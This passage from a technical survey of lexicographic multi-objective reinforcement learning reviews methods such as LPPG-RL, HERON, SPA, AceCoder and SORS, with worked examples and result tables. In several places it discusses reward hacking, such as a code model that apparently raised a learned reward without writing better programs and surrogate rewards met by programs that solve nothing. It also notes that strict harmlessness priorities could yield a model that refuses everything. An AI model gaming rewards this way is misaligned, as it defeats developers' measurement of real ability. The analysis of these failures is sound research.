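Tercan and Prabhu found another group of tasks on which the method and its later variants fail. In these tasks, the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the quality of the path taken, and the agent may never reach the goal. The methods fail because the Bellman equation, which justifies the Q-learning update for a single reward, does not hold for ordered objectives with targets.

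Small allowances can add up. For example, a robot earns 1 point for returning to its dock, the discount factor is 0.99, and saving energy is the second priority. Waiting one step lowers the value of docking by at most 0.01, so with a threshold of 0.02 it counts as a tie with heading for the dock. Waiting uses less energy, so the robot waits. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never docks.

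Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which this kind of learning does work. The policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the threshold is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' true values. Read literally, no threshold can meet this condition when two actions tie exactly, because the smallest difference is then zero. But the second reward matters only when actions tie, so the condition presumably means the smallest difference above zero. In general, nobody knows that difference in advance.

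For a larger threshold $\varepsilon$, Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy eventually falls short of the best possible first reward by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the docking example, this is 0.02/0.01 = 2 points. A robot that never docks loses only 1 point, so the guarantee does not rule it out. A threshold of 0.0001 would limit the loss to 0.01 points.

### Weights that change during training

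Choosing level by level requires a list of actions to compare, so it doesn't suit a robot that can set its wheels to any speed. For such cases, Skalse and colleagues offer a second method based on policy gradients. A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a reward fastest.

1. The program trains the policy to avoid collisions until the rate stops falling, at 0.02 per run, say.
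2. It then trains the policy to deliver more parcels while keeping the collision rate close to 0.02. To do this, it adds the collision objective with a weight $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when the rate is too high and lowers it, though never below zero, when the rate is within the limit.
3. Finally, it trains the policy to save energy, with a limit on collisions and another on lost parcels.

To save time, the actual algorithm runs these stages together, with slower learning rates for the lower levels. Each update is a weighted sum of the levels' gradients. The weights change with the current policy's behaviour, unlike fixed weights, which generally can't express a strict order.

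Skalse and colleagues warn that their algorithms guarantee safety only in the policy that training eventually reaches, not during learning. The robot should therefore learn in a simulator.

### How a constraint differs

Constrained training often adjusts a weight in the same way, but the engineer sets the limit in advance. The lexicographic method first finds the best achievable level and then uses that as the limit. Skalse and colleagues consider this an advantage because the engineer doesn't need to know how safe a policy can be in a given environment.

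Safe RLHF (2023) applies constrained training to language models. It fits a reward model to comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model to separate comparisons of harmlessness. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. As with any constraint, training does not push the language model to become safer once it meets the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, many harmless responses can also offset a harmful one.

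A strict priority order could select a language model that refuses every request, just as it can favour a robot that never leaves its dock. A developer who wants a useful model needs to set a limit or target at which harmlessness is good enough.

Targets also make the two approaches easier to combine. As Tercan and Prabhu point out, if some policy can meet all the targets, their order makes no difference and ordinary constrained training is enough. Otherwise the engineer can add the targets in order of importance until no policy meets them all. With seven targets this takes up to seven rounds of training, or three with a binary search.

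### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Instead of adjusting weights, an algorithm can change the direction of each update so that it doesn't damage the higher levels. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, compute a gradient $g_i$ for each level and look for the direction $d$ that is closest to the gradient of the lowest level, $g_M$:

$$\min_d \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every level } i.$$

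The condition means that a very small step in direction $d$ does not make any level worse.

Suppose the policy has two parameters, the gradient for avoiding collisions is (1, 0), and the gradient for delivering parcels is (−3, 2). Adding them gives (−2, 2), which increases collisions. The projection removes the part of the parcel gradient that increases collisions and leaves (0, 2). The robot still improves at delivering parcels, and its collision rate stays the same to a first approximation.

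With more levels, correcting the direction for one can make it harmful to another. Qiu and colleagues therefore use Dykstra's algorithm, which goes through the levels repeatedly, keeping track of earlier corrections, until it finds the closest acceptable direction. With three levels, the algorithm took about 1 millisecond, compared with 18 or more for general-purpose solvers. This speed advantage disappeared at around 100 goals.

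The projection protects the higher levels but may not improve them. In the example, the update (0, 2) does not reduce collisions. LPPG-RL therefore picks a level at random for each update, follows that level's gradient, and protects only the levels above it. If no useful direction exists, it moves up a level. Qiu and colleagues call this "subproblem exploration".

They also prove that training converges if the steps are small enough. The largest step they allow is proportional to $g_i^{\top} d$, the rate at which the update improves a level. But this rate is zero when the projection has just removed a conflict, as it is for collisions in the example. The largest allowed step is then also zero, so the proof doesn't guarantee convergence in the cases the projection is meant to handle.

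### What LPPG-RL achieved

The main tests used a simulated square map. The agent's priorities, from highest to lowest, were to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method and with an earlier projection method by Tercan and Prabhu, which can also keep the update further away from directions that harm a higher-priority objective. The table shows average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each.

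| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random levels | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full version of LPPG-RL reliably avoided the obstacle, and the detour lowered its return for the goal. However, it scored 98 on the most important criterion while the others scored 100, so it would rank last under a strict order with no threshold. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing 2 points to random exploration.

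In a test with two goals, LPPG-RL was the only method to complete all four tasks. But Tercan and Prabhu's method had an equal or higher average score on each of the first three, with 98 against 96 for staying on the map, 0 for both on the obstacle, and 631 against 587 for the first goal. These differences are within the spread between training runs. LPPG-RL was clearly better only on the fourth task, which comes last in the strict priority order.

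A harder test used a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls. Its goals, in order of priority, were to stay upright, move forward and save effort. Qiu and colleagues compared LPPG-RL with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trained on the usual weighted sum of the three objectives.

| Method | Staying upright | Moving forward | Cost of effort (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 571 | 62 | 27 |
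| LPPG-RL | 543 | 108 | 16 |

LPPG-RL did better on the two lower criteria and slightly worse on the top one, though again within the spread. Qiu and colleagues explain that random selection leaves only part of the training for staying upright. The robot earns 5 points per step upright, so it fell after about 110 steps with either method and had not mastered its first priority. LPPG-RL seems good at making progress on every level, but these tests don't show that it follows the priority order more strictly than the alternatives.

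### A guarantee on what learning costs

Convergence proofs describe the final policy but not how much the agent loses on the way. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best policy over all its episodes. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, present what they describe as the first algorithm for several objectives with a proven limit on regret. It applies when the rewards and the changes between states are linear functions of $d$ known features. For the objective at level $i$, after $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret grows no faster than

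$$(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1})\, d H^2 \sqrt{K},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the objectives conflict.

The factor in brackets is 1 for the top objective, so lower objectives don't add to its limit. If $\lambda$ is 2, the factor is 3 for the second objective and 7 for the third. Because the total grows with the square root of $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

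The limit is still very loose. With 10 features and 50 steps per episode, it is $25{,}000\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. If each step earns at most 1 point, the loss can't exceed 50 points per episode, so the limit is uninformative until after 250,000 episodes.

If the environment is only approximately linear, with an error of $\epsilon$, the limit has an extra term proportional to $\epsilon d H^2 K$, so the average loss may not shrink to zero. In the same example, keeping this term below 1 point per episode for the top objective requires an error below 0.00004, which is unrealistic for a reward model learned from people's answers.

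### Training a language model directly on pairs

Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model, starts from the usual goal of maximising a reward without moving too far from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy for this goal gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the goal penalises changes. Solving for the reward gives

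$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The constant cancels in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so one can substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fit the language model directly to the labelled pairs.

For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and two responses differ in reward by 1, training has made the better one about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other. For 200-word responses, this takes an average change of only about 5% per word.

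This approach still combines the comparisons from all levels into one implied reward, so it has the same trade-offs as training on a single learned reward. A tree or a set of ordered scores can put correctness first in every pair, but training doesn't enforce that order in new responses.

### HERON on HelpSteer

Bukharin and colleagues tested this approach on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Their comparison tree put correctness first, followed by helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used Direct Preference Optimization to train Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, on the resulting pairs.

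For comparison, they trained the same model on weighted sums of the five scores using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. Three reward models and the language model Claude 3 Sonnet then compared each trained model with Phi-2 as it was before this training. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Judge | Equal weights | Falling weights | HERON |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-Flow | 54.7% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
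| PairRM | 58.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% |
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 52.5% | 63.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57.5% | 56.9% | 63.8% |

Bukharin and colleagues report averages of 64.6% for HERON and 57.1% for falling weights. The four individual figures for HERON average 64.1%, but HERON won with every judge.

The results suggest that the tree captures human principles better than a weighted sum. But the methods used different training algorithms, so the gain could come from Direct Preference Optimization instead. Using Direct Preference Optimization on pairs ordered by a weighted sum would have separated the two explanations. The judges chose whichever response was better overall, so their verdicts don't show whether the model put correctness first.

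### How SPA builds its pairs

*SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment), from November 2025, comes closer to that missing comparison. The method puts one goal, such as harmlessness or honesty, strictly before helpfulness. It needs no human labels because the language model writes and scores its own training data.

1. For each prompt, the model writes three or five different responses.
2. It scores each from 1 to 10 on both goals, following written definitions.
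3. It reads all the responses and their scores, writes one improved response, and scores that too.
4. A first filter drops the prompt unless the improved response scores higher than all the others on both goals.
5. A second filter drops the prompt if the scores vary too much, or if they vary so little or so uniformly that they contain too little information.
6. The program pairs the remaining responses. The one with the higher score on the first goal wins, and helpfulness decides only if they tie. Pairs with small differences drop out.
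7. The model trains on the pairs with a variant of SimPO. This method resembles Direct Preference Optimization, but it uses the average probability per word and needs no copy of the original model. Averaging reduces the tendency to favour long responses.

The second filter is based on a check with 400 prompts. Scores from a weaker model, Mistral-7B, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on prompts whose scores varied little, but agreement fell sharply once the sample included prompts with highly variable scores.

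Two parts of the design weaken the strict order. The first filter ensures that the improved response is better on both goals, so pairs that include it never involve a conflict between the goals. With five original responses, these make up 5 of the 15 possible pairs.

The loss also gives each pair a weight based on the difference between the two responses' total scores. This can exclude the pairs for which a strict priority matters most. Suppose one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6. The first ranks higher because it is safer, but both total 13, so the pair has zero weight and no effect on training.

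### What SPA achieved

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 300 or 400 prompts per dataset and tested them on 500. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10. Its choices matched those of four human judges in 76% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset and goal. The table shows the Llama results on two datasets of risky prompts, WildGuard and SafeRLHF (which shares its name with the training method).

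| Training | SafeRLHF: harmless | SafeRLHF: helpful | WildGuard: harmless | WildGuard: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 5.23 | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Imitating the winning responses | 9.68 | 5.57 | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA with Direct Preference Optimization | 9.96 | 5.80 | 8.35 | 5.93 |
| SPA without weights on pairs | 9.87 | 6.98 | 8.92 | 5.45 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 | 8.85 | 6.22 |

SPA improved both goals on both datasets. Accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark changed by no more than about 2%, so the training did little damage elsewhere. But SPA would not rank first on either dataset under a strict order, because another version was more harmless on each. On WildGuard, weighting the pairs raised helpfulness by 0.77 points and lowered harmlessness by 0.07, which fits the concern about pairs with conflicting goals.

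The results also depend on which model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored SPA at 8.22 and the imitation model at 7.46 for harmlessness on WildGuard, the reverse of GPT-4o's order.

The most useful comparison is with a model trained with the same loss on pairs chosen by a weighted sum. With weights of 9 to 1 in favour of harmlessness, that model matched SPA's harmlessness score of 9.90 on SafeRLHF, but its helpfulness score of 6.17 was almost a point lower than SPA's. This supports SPA as a whole, although its improved responses and filters may explain part of the gain.

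The results from other weights suggest that small differences may not be reliable. Raising the ratio from 7:3 to 8:2 should have made the model more harmless, but its harmlessness score fell from 9.80 to 9.30.

Like HERON, SPA can repeat its procedure as the model changes. On WildGuard, a second round raised helpfulness to 6.49 with the same prompts and to 6.35 with new ones. Further rounds added little.

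### Costs and choices

A single learned reward is the simplest choice for a robot. It requires one extra model and regular updates. The updates take little effort when a comparison tree supplies the labels, but they take up the operator's time when she has to answer questions in every round. This approach suits an operator who can accept some exchange rate between collisions and parcels, provided someone checks the rate the reward model has learned.

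Separate rewards take more work, because the program has to estimate values and usually gradients for every level, and the engineer needs separate comparisons for each criterion that a sensor can't measure. Errors in a learned reward are also more serious at the top level. If two routes are equally safe but the reward model scores them 0.02 apart, a policy that follows a strict order will choose between them based on that error, regardless of how many parcels each route delivers. The threshold has to be larger than such errors but small enough not to add up over many steps, as it did for the robot that never docked. Separate rewards are worth the extra work when a good simulator is available and no number of parcels should make up for a collision.

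For language models, direct training on ordered pairs requires the least computation. With five responses per prompt, SPA needs twelve calls to the model to write, score and improve them, or 3,600 calls for 300 prompts. Direct training is a reasonable choice when the developer wants to improve both goals and can tolerate occasional failures on the higher-priority one. If a single harmful response is unacceptable, the developer needs a separate check that blocks such responses before anyone sees them.

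## Using priorities when the main reward is sparse

A language model that writes programs may earn 1 point when a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. *RM -RF* (2026) describes such rewards as sparse because only a complete, working program earns anything. An ordered list of signals can help, with the sparse reward at level 1 and surrogate signals below it. A surrogate such as whether a failed program crashed or printed the wrong answer matters only as a hint of how close the model came to a working program, whereas the warehouse operator cares about energy for its own sake.

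### Why pass or fail teaches little

If 2% of a model's programs pass all their tests, exactly one program passes in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of pairs, and the other 96.1% tie.

Larger groups have the same problem. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the formula for the advantage of response $i$, which sets the size of its correction:

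$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven each have an advantage of −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. The table shows how often this happens.

| Programs that pass | Pairs with exactly one pass | Groups of eight that all fail |
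|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% |
| 30% | 42% | 6% |

These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. If 2% is an average over easy and hard problems, even more groups fail completely.

### Breaking the ties

Suppose that of every 100 programs, 2 pass, 38 run but fail a test, 40 crash and 20 don't compile, so they cannot start. If the type of failure breaks ties, a comparison tree can order 66% of pairs instead of 3.9%. All eight programs in a group have the same outcome only about once in a thousand groups.

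*CodeRL* (2022) puts the same four outcomes into a single reward with fixed values.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 1.0 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Crashes | −0.6 |
| Does not compile | −1.0 |

CodeRL also has the model write a baseline program by always choosing the most likely next word, and subtracts that program's reward from the rewards of the other programs. If the baseline crashes, a program that runs but fails a test gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.3, so the model can learn from an imperfect program. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the outcome from the code and helps spread the reward over the program's individual words.

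Later methods get feedback from inside the program. *RM -RF* mentions one that labels every line by compiling altered versions of the code, and another that runs alternative versions during a tree search and improved correctness by 26.9%.

### How HERON learned to write programs

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on this problem with three signals. The most important was the share of tests a program passes, followed by the type of error and the program's similarity to an expert's solution. To measure similarity, they compared the programs' syntax trees, which show how statements and expressions are nested.

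The share of tests passed is a less sparse reward than one given only for passing them all. But HERON usually treats two programs as tied on a signal unless they differ by more than one standard deviation. If that is 0.3, a program that passes every test ties with one that passes 80%, and less important signals decide which ranks higher. An engineer can avoid this by making "passes every test", a yes-or-no signal, the most important one. Its standard deviation is never above 0.5, so a program that passes every test always ranks above one that doesn't.

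The training had four steps.

1. The language model, CodeT5plus-large, learned to imitate expert solutions. This is called behaviour cloning.
2. It wrote 20 programs for each training problem.
3. The comparison tree labelled pairs of programs, including some expert solutions, and a reward model with 220 million parameters trained on them. Bukharin and colleagues kept the reward model small because such models often overfit.
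4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model using the learned rewards of these same programs. An extra term in the loss kept it close to the programs it had imitated.

At a pass rate of 2%, all 20 of the model's own programs fail on two thirds of problems. Expert solutions give the reward model working examples for these problems, but the reward model might learn to recognise code written by experts instead of code that works.

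Bukharin and colleagues compared HERON with CodeRL's reward and with one based on PPOCoder, a 2023 method. The PPOCoder-based reward is CodeRL's reward plus the similarity to expert solutions multiplied by a weight, for which they tried four values from 0.001 to 1. They left out the other signals in the original PPOCoder reward because of the resources needed to tune them, so the results don't show how well the full method would do.

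### Results on APPS and MBPP

The main test used APPS, a set of Python problems with 5,000 set aside for testing. Each model generated 200 programs per problem. The table shows Pass@K, the percentage of problems solved within K attempts.

| Training | 1 attempt | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 1.59 | 3.82 | 5.19 | 6.74 | 6.74 |
| PPOCoder-based reward | 1.23 | 3.08 | 4.19 | 5.50 | 7.62 |
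| CodeRL's reward | 1.71 | 4.12 | 5.57 | 7.26 | 9.81 |
| HERON | 1.72 | 4.19 | 5.71 | 7.49 | 10.19 |

With one attempt per problem, HERON's lead over CodeRL's reward is 0.01 percentage points, or half a problem out of 5,000. With 50 attempts, the lead is 0.38 points, or 19 problems. Bukharin and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant for larger numbers of attempts. Most of the gain comes from easier problems. With 50 attempts, HERON solved 24.6% of the introductory problems, compared with 23.7% for CodeRL's reward, and 4.53% of the competition problems, compared with 4.51%.

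One of the figures for cloning must be wrong. The 2024 preprint and the ICML version both give 6.74% for 20 attempts and again for 50, although the extra 30 attempts should have solved more problems. The comparison with cloning at 50 attempts is therefore unreliable, but this does not affect the comparison between HERON and CodeRL's reward.

In a second measurement, the models submitted only programs that passed the example tests in the problem statement. The model trained with HERON solved 5.74% of problems with one attempt and 9.43% with 20, compared with 5.73% and 8.96% for the model trained with CodeRL's reward.

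Bukharin and colleagues suggest that HERON's reward promotes a wider variety of solutions, because a program that fails some tests can still score well if it looks promising. Variety would help most when the model has many attempts, as on APPS. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern reversed when they tested the models on 974 basic Python problems from MBPP without further training. HERON led by 0.82 points at one attempt (7.40% against 6.58%), but by only 0.30 points at five (16.54% against 16.24%).

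These models are far behind those of 2026. Even in early 2025, *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang et al., 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 82.8% of problems in a later version of MBPP at the first attempt. Such a model rarely faces a sparse reward on basic exercises. The HERON results matter more for tasks that are as hard for today's models as APPS was for CodeT5.

### Rescaling the reward after training

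HERON's results on code also depend on an adjustment that Bukharin and colleagues made after training the reward model. They multiplied each program's learned reward by $\alpha^F$, where $F$ is 3 for a program that passes all tests, 2 for one that fails a test and 1 for one with any other error. They tried 1, 2 and 3 for $\alpha$. A value of 1 leaves the rewards unchanged, while 3 multiplies the reward by 27 for a program that passes all tests and by 3 for one with an error other than a failed test.

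Suppose the reward model scores a working program at 3, one that fails a test at 2 and one that crashes at 1. The language model can write a program that is sure to run but fail the test, or attempt a solution that will either work or crash. Without rescaling, attempting the solution gives a higher average score only if the chance of success is above 50%. With $\alpha = 3$, the scores become 81, 18 and 3, and the threshold falls to about 19%.

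The adjustment assumes that the learned rewards are positive, but comparisons don't determine the zero point. If a working program has a reward of −1 and a crashing one −2, multiplying by 27 and 3 gives −27 and −6, so the crashing program now ranks higher. Shifting all the rewards above zero before multiplying prevents this.

Bukharin and colleagues do not compare results with and without rescaling, so part of HERON's small lead may come from this extra tuning rather than from the comparison tree.

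### AceCoder's pairs from test results

Zeng and colleagues also build pairs from test results, but they use only one signal. Their method, AceCoder, starts by producing the tests.

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites 124,000 existing programming questions and invents about 20 tests for each.
2. A stronger programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, writes a solution to each question. The program deletes every test that this solution fails, then drops questions with fewer than five tests left. This leaves 87,149 questions and 1.38 million tests.
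3. A model writes 16 programs for each question, and the program records the share of tests that each one passes.
4. A pair enters the training data if the better program passes more than 80% of the tests, the worse one passes at least one, and their shares differ by more than 40 percentage points.

For example, a program that passes 90% of its tests beats one that passes 45%. A program that passes 75% never counts as a winner. Zeng and colleagues exclude programs that pass no tests because a missing software package or a minor syntax error often causes these failures.

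These rules produced about 307,000 pairs from 46,618 questions, or 53% of the total (the paper gives 37%). The other questions produced no pairs, including any on which no program passed more than 80% of the tests. AceCoder therefore has no pairs for the hardest problems, where HERON's lower levels could still distinguish a crash from a wrong answer. It also never compares a perfect program with one that fails a single test, because the gap between them is too small.

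The filtering in step 2 improves the data, although it can delete correct tests that the stronger model fails. When the reward model picked the best of 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over several programming benchmarks was 47.7% with filtering and 45.2% without.

Zeng and colleagues then compared the learned reward with the sparse one in reinforcement learning. The sparse reward was 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise. The table shows average benchmark scores.

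| Starting model (7 billion parameters) | Before | Learned reward | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

The sparse reward did better in two of the three cases, including by 3.2 points for the base model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this model found ways to raise the learned reward without writing better programs. Consistent with this, the learned reward raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, from 61.6% to 83.5%, but lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a harder test, from 28.7% to 25.7%.

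The sparse reward had an advantage, however, because Zeng and colleagues kept only the quarter of questions with low average pass rates and high variation between programs for this training. High variation makes it more likely that some programs in a group of eight pass and others fail. Choosing such questions is a simple remedy for sparse rewards, as long as the model already solves some of them.

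### Learning a dense reward from a sparse one

A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every time step. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) presents SORS, a method that learns a dense reward without surrogate signals or human answers by repeating three steps.

1. The agent acts, and the program stores its trajectories along with the sparse reward that each one earned.
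2. The program draws random pairs of trajectories and labels the one with the higher return as better. A reward model that scores single steps trains on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The policy trains on the learned reward, which replaces the sparse one.

Although the labels give the agent no new information, the reward model has to divide each trajectory's score among its steps, so it learns which states tend to occur in successful runs. Even before a run succeeds, the policy then gets feedback for reaching those states.

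Memarian and colleagues tested SORS on six simulated robots, including the Hopper, the Ant and a humanoid. They withheld each robot's reward and gave the accumulated total every 20 steps. All six robots learned faster with SORS than with the delayed reward. All except HalfCheetah learned about as fast with SORS as with the original dense reward, and Swimmer ended up with a better policy. Each learning curve is an average of five training runs.

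Runs are much easier to rank when rewards are delayed than when they are pass-or-fail. Delaying a reward doesn't change a run's total, so two runs almost always have different returns, and SORS can order nearly every pair. With pass-or-fail rewards, if only 2% of runs succeed, 96% of pairs tie. The published loss still treats one run in each tied pair as the winner, based only on the order in which the program draws them. Over many pairs, this pushes the tied runs' scores together. Before the first success, all runs tie, so SORS can't learn which ones are better. A comparison tree with surrogate signals can rank runs before then, but only if the engineer knows which signals indicate progress.

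SORS comes with a theorem that two rewards have the same best policies if they rank all possible trajectories in the same order and the same action in the same state always has the same result. When outcomes depend on chance, the order alone is not enough, as in the earlier example of the warehouse robot's short cut. For the theorem to apply, the learned reward must rank every possible trajectory correctly, including those the agent has never tried. Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions.

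### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is an older way to add hints, with a stronger guarantee. According to Memarian and colleagues, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best. The engineer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it earns a bonus of

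$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 100 points for reaching a shelf 10 metres away and nothing before that. If the engineer adds 1 point for every metre of progress, the robot can collect points forever by driving back and forth. If the engineer instead rewards changes in a potential equal to minus the distance to the shelf, with no discounting, the robot loses 3 points when it backs up 3 metres and regains them when it returns, so the detour earns no extra points.

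The engineer also has to give every final state the same potential, for instance 0. The bonuses over a run then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every run that starts 10 metres away earns 10 bonus points in total, whether or not the robot arrives, so the bonus can't make one policy better than another, even if outcomes depend on chance. It only lets the robot learn earlier which moves were good.

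Potential-based shaping can't help when a language model writes a whole program and the computer scores it once. If writing the program counts as a single step, all eight programs in a group start from the same prompt and get the same bonus. Subtracting the group's average reward removes that bonus, so a group in which every program fails still provides no learning signal. Shaping could help an agent that revises its code many times, if the potential is the number of tests that the current draft passes. An extra reward for programs that compile differs from potential-based shaping because it changes the total reward and can change which policy is best.

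The learned rewards of HERON, AceCoder and SORS have no such guarantee. An engineer could combine the two approaches by keeping the sparse reward and using a learned score as the potential. Memarian and colleagues considered this but rejected it because potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent better initial estimates of each state's value, and further training can erase the effect.

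### Rewards from counted wins

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) turns rankings directly into rewards. Wang and colleagues designed it for language-model judges, which read two responses, explain their reasoning and name the better one. Earlier methods used the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward, but after the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1 and is a poor measure of how good the response is.

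In the simplest version of the method, the judge compares the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward is its number of wins. In another version, the judge compares every response with a fixed set of reference responses, called anchors. The judge can also vote several times on each pair, and a further step removes cycles in the preferences by discarding those with the fewest votes.

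Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 7,500 prompts. The table shows the results with a judge of the same size.

| Reward | Chat (AlpacaEval2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 27.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Score from an ordinary reward model | 33.2 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
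| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Counting wins did better than both earlier kinds of reward on all three benchmarks. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only in larger groups. Comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 comparisons, while comparing each of them with eight anchors takes 64.

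The experiments did not include programming or pass-or-fail rewards, but the method would give a signal in groups where every program fails. Suppose that in a group of eight, three programs run but fail a test, three crash and two don't compile. If a comparison tree is used to compare them, they get 5, 2 and 0 wins each, respectively. The GRPO formula turns these wins into advantages of 1.19, −0.31 and −1.32, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give all eight programs an advantage of 0.

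But the number of wins does not show how large the differences between programs are. If one program passes and the surrogates rank the seven failures without ties, the wins run from 7 down to 0. The working program's advantage falls from 2.65 with a pass-or-fail reward to 1.53, and the best failure's advantage rises from −0.38 to 1.09. Training would then reinforce the three best failures as well as the working program.

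### Programs that run and solve nothing

*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes a 2022 method that rewarded all code that compiled and penalised the rest. A program that always prints 0 would earn that reward on every problem.

Other surrogates have similar weaknesses. If the task is to decide whether a number is prime and six of the ten tests use numbers that aren't, a program that always answers "no" passes 60% of them. A program with one small mistake might pass fewer. Similarity to an expert's solution is also a poor guide to correctness. *CodeRL* cites several studies in which the two correlated very weakly, and a single extra space can break a program. Bukharin and colleagues measured similarity as the share of the generated program's syntax tree that also appears in the expert's, so a very short program could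 score highly by matching one small part of the expert's program.

CodeRL's reward can favour such programs even though it is highest for a full pass. A program that is sure to run and fail receives −0.3. A serious attempt receives 1 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't compile, so its average reward is higher only if its chance of passing is above 35%. On harder problems, a model that maximises this reward would therefore write a program that is sure to run and fail instead of attempting a solution.

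A comparison tree with a strict top level never labels an empty program as better than a working one. However, few labels involve a working program. In the earlier example with four outcomes, the top level decides only 6% of the pairs that the tree can order, and surrogates decide the other 94%. Adding expert solutions to the data raises the top level's share, and the engineer can also give the pairs decided at that level more weight in the loss.

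A minimum standard for winners helps too. Under AceCoder's 80% rule, the program that always answers "no" could only be the loser in a comparison. However, a problem yields no pairs if none of its programs meets the standard.

For methods that work with groups of programs, the engineer can use pass or fail alone when at least one program passes, and use surrogates only when all fail. Groups where all fail need a smaller weight. Otherwise, in a group of eight where one program runs without solving the problem and seven crash, GRPO gives the first an advantage of 2.65, the same as a real solution gets when the other seven fail. At a pass rate of 2%, groups of eight without a solution are also almost six times as common as those with one. Multiplying the advantages in groups without a solution by 0.1 would leave some guidance for hard problems while keeping most of the training focused on real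 solutions.

The surrogates matter less once the model improves. At a pass rate of 30%, only 6% of groups fail completely, and the engineer can switch the surrogates off. If the pass rate stays near 2% while more and more programs run without errors, the model is probably learning to satisfy the surrogates instead, and training longer on the same reward is unlikely to help.

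## Checking that the learned reward keeps the priorities

Priorities can get lost in the labels, in the reward model or in the policy, so the engineer should check each one before moving on to the next. Checking the labels and the reward model takes little computation, but the later checks require trained policies.

### Asking people about the tree's labels

The engineer first shows the operator pairs of runs that the comparison tree has labelled, without the labels, and asks which run in each pair is better. The operator's answers can reveal a wrong priority order, a threshold that is too wide or a missing signal. Later tests against the tree's labels cannot find these faults, because a reward model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, would pass.

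If collisions decide 3% of the pairs, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain only about three that collisions decided. A better sample has 30 pairs from each level and 30 from the pairs the tree discarded. If the person checking the labels agrees with all 30 at a level, the error rate there is probably below 10%.

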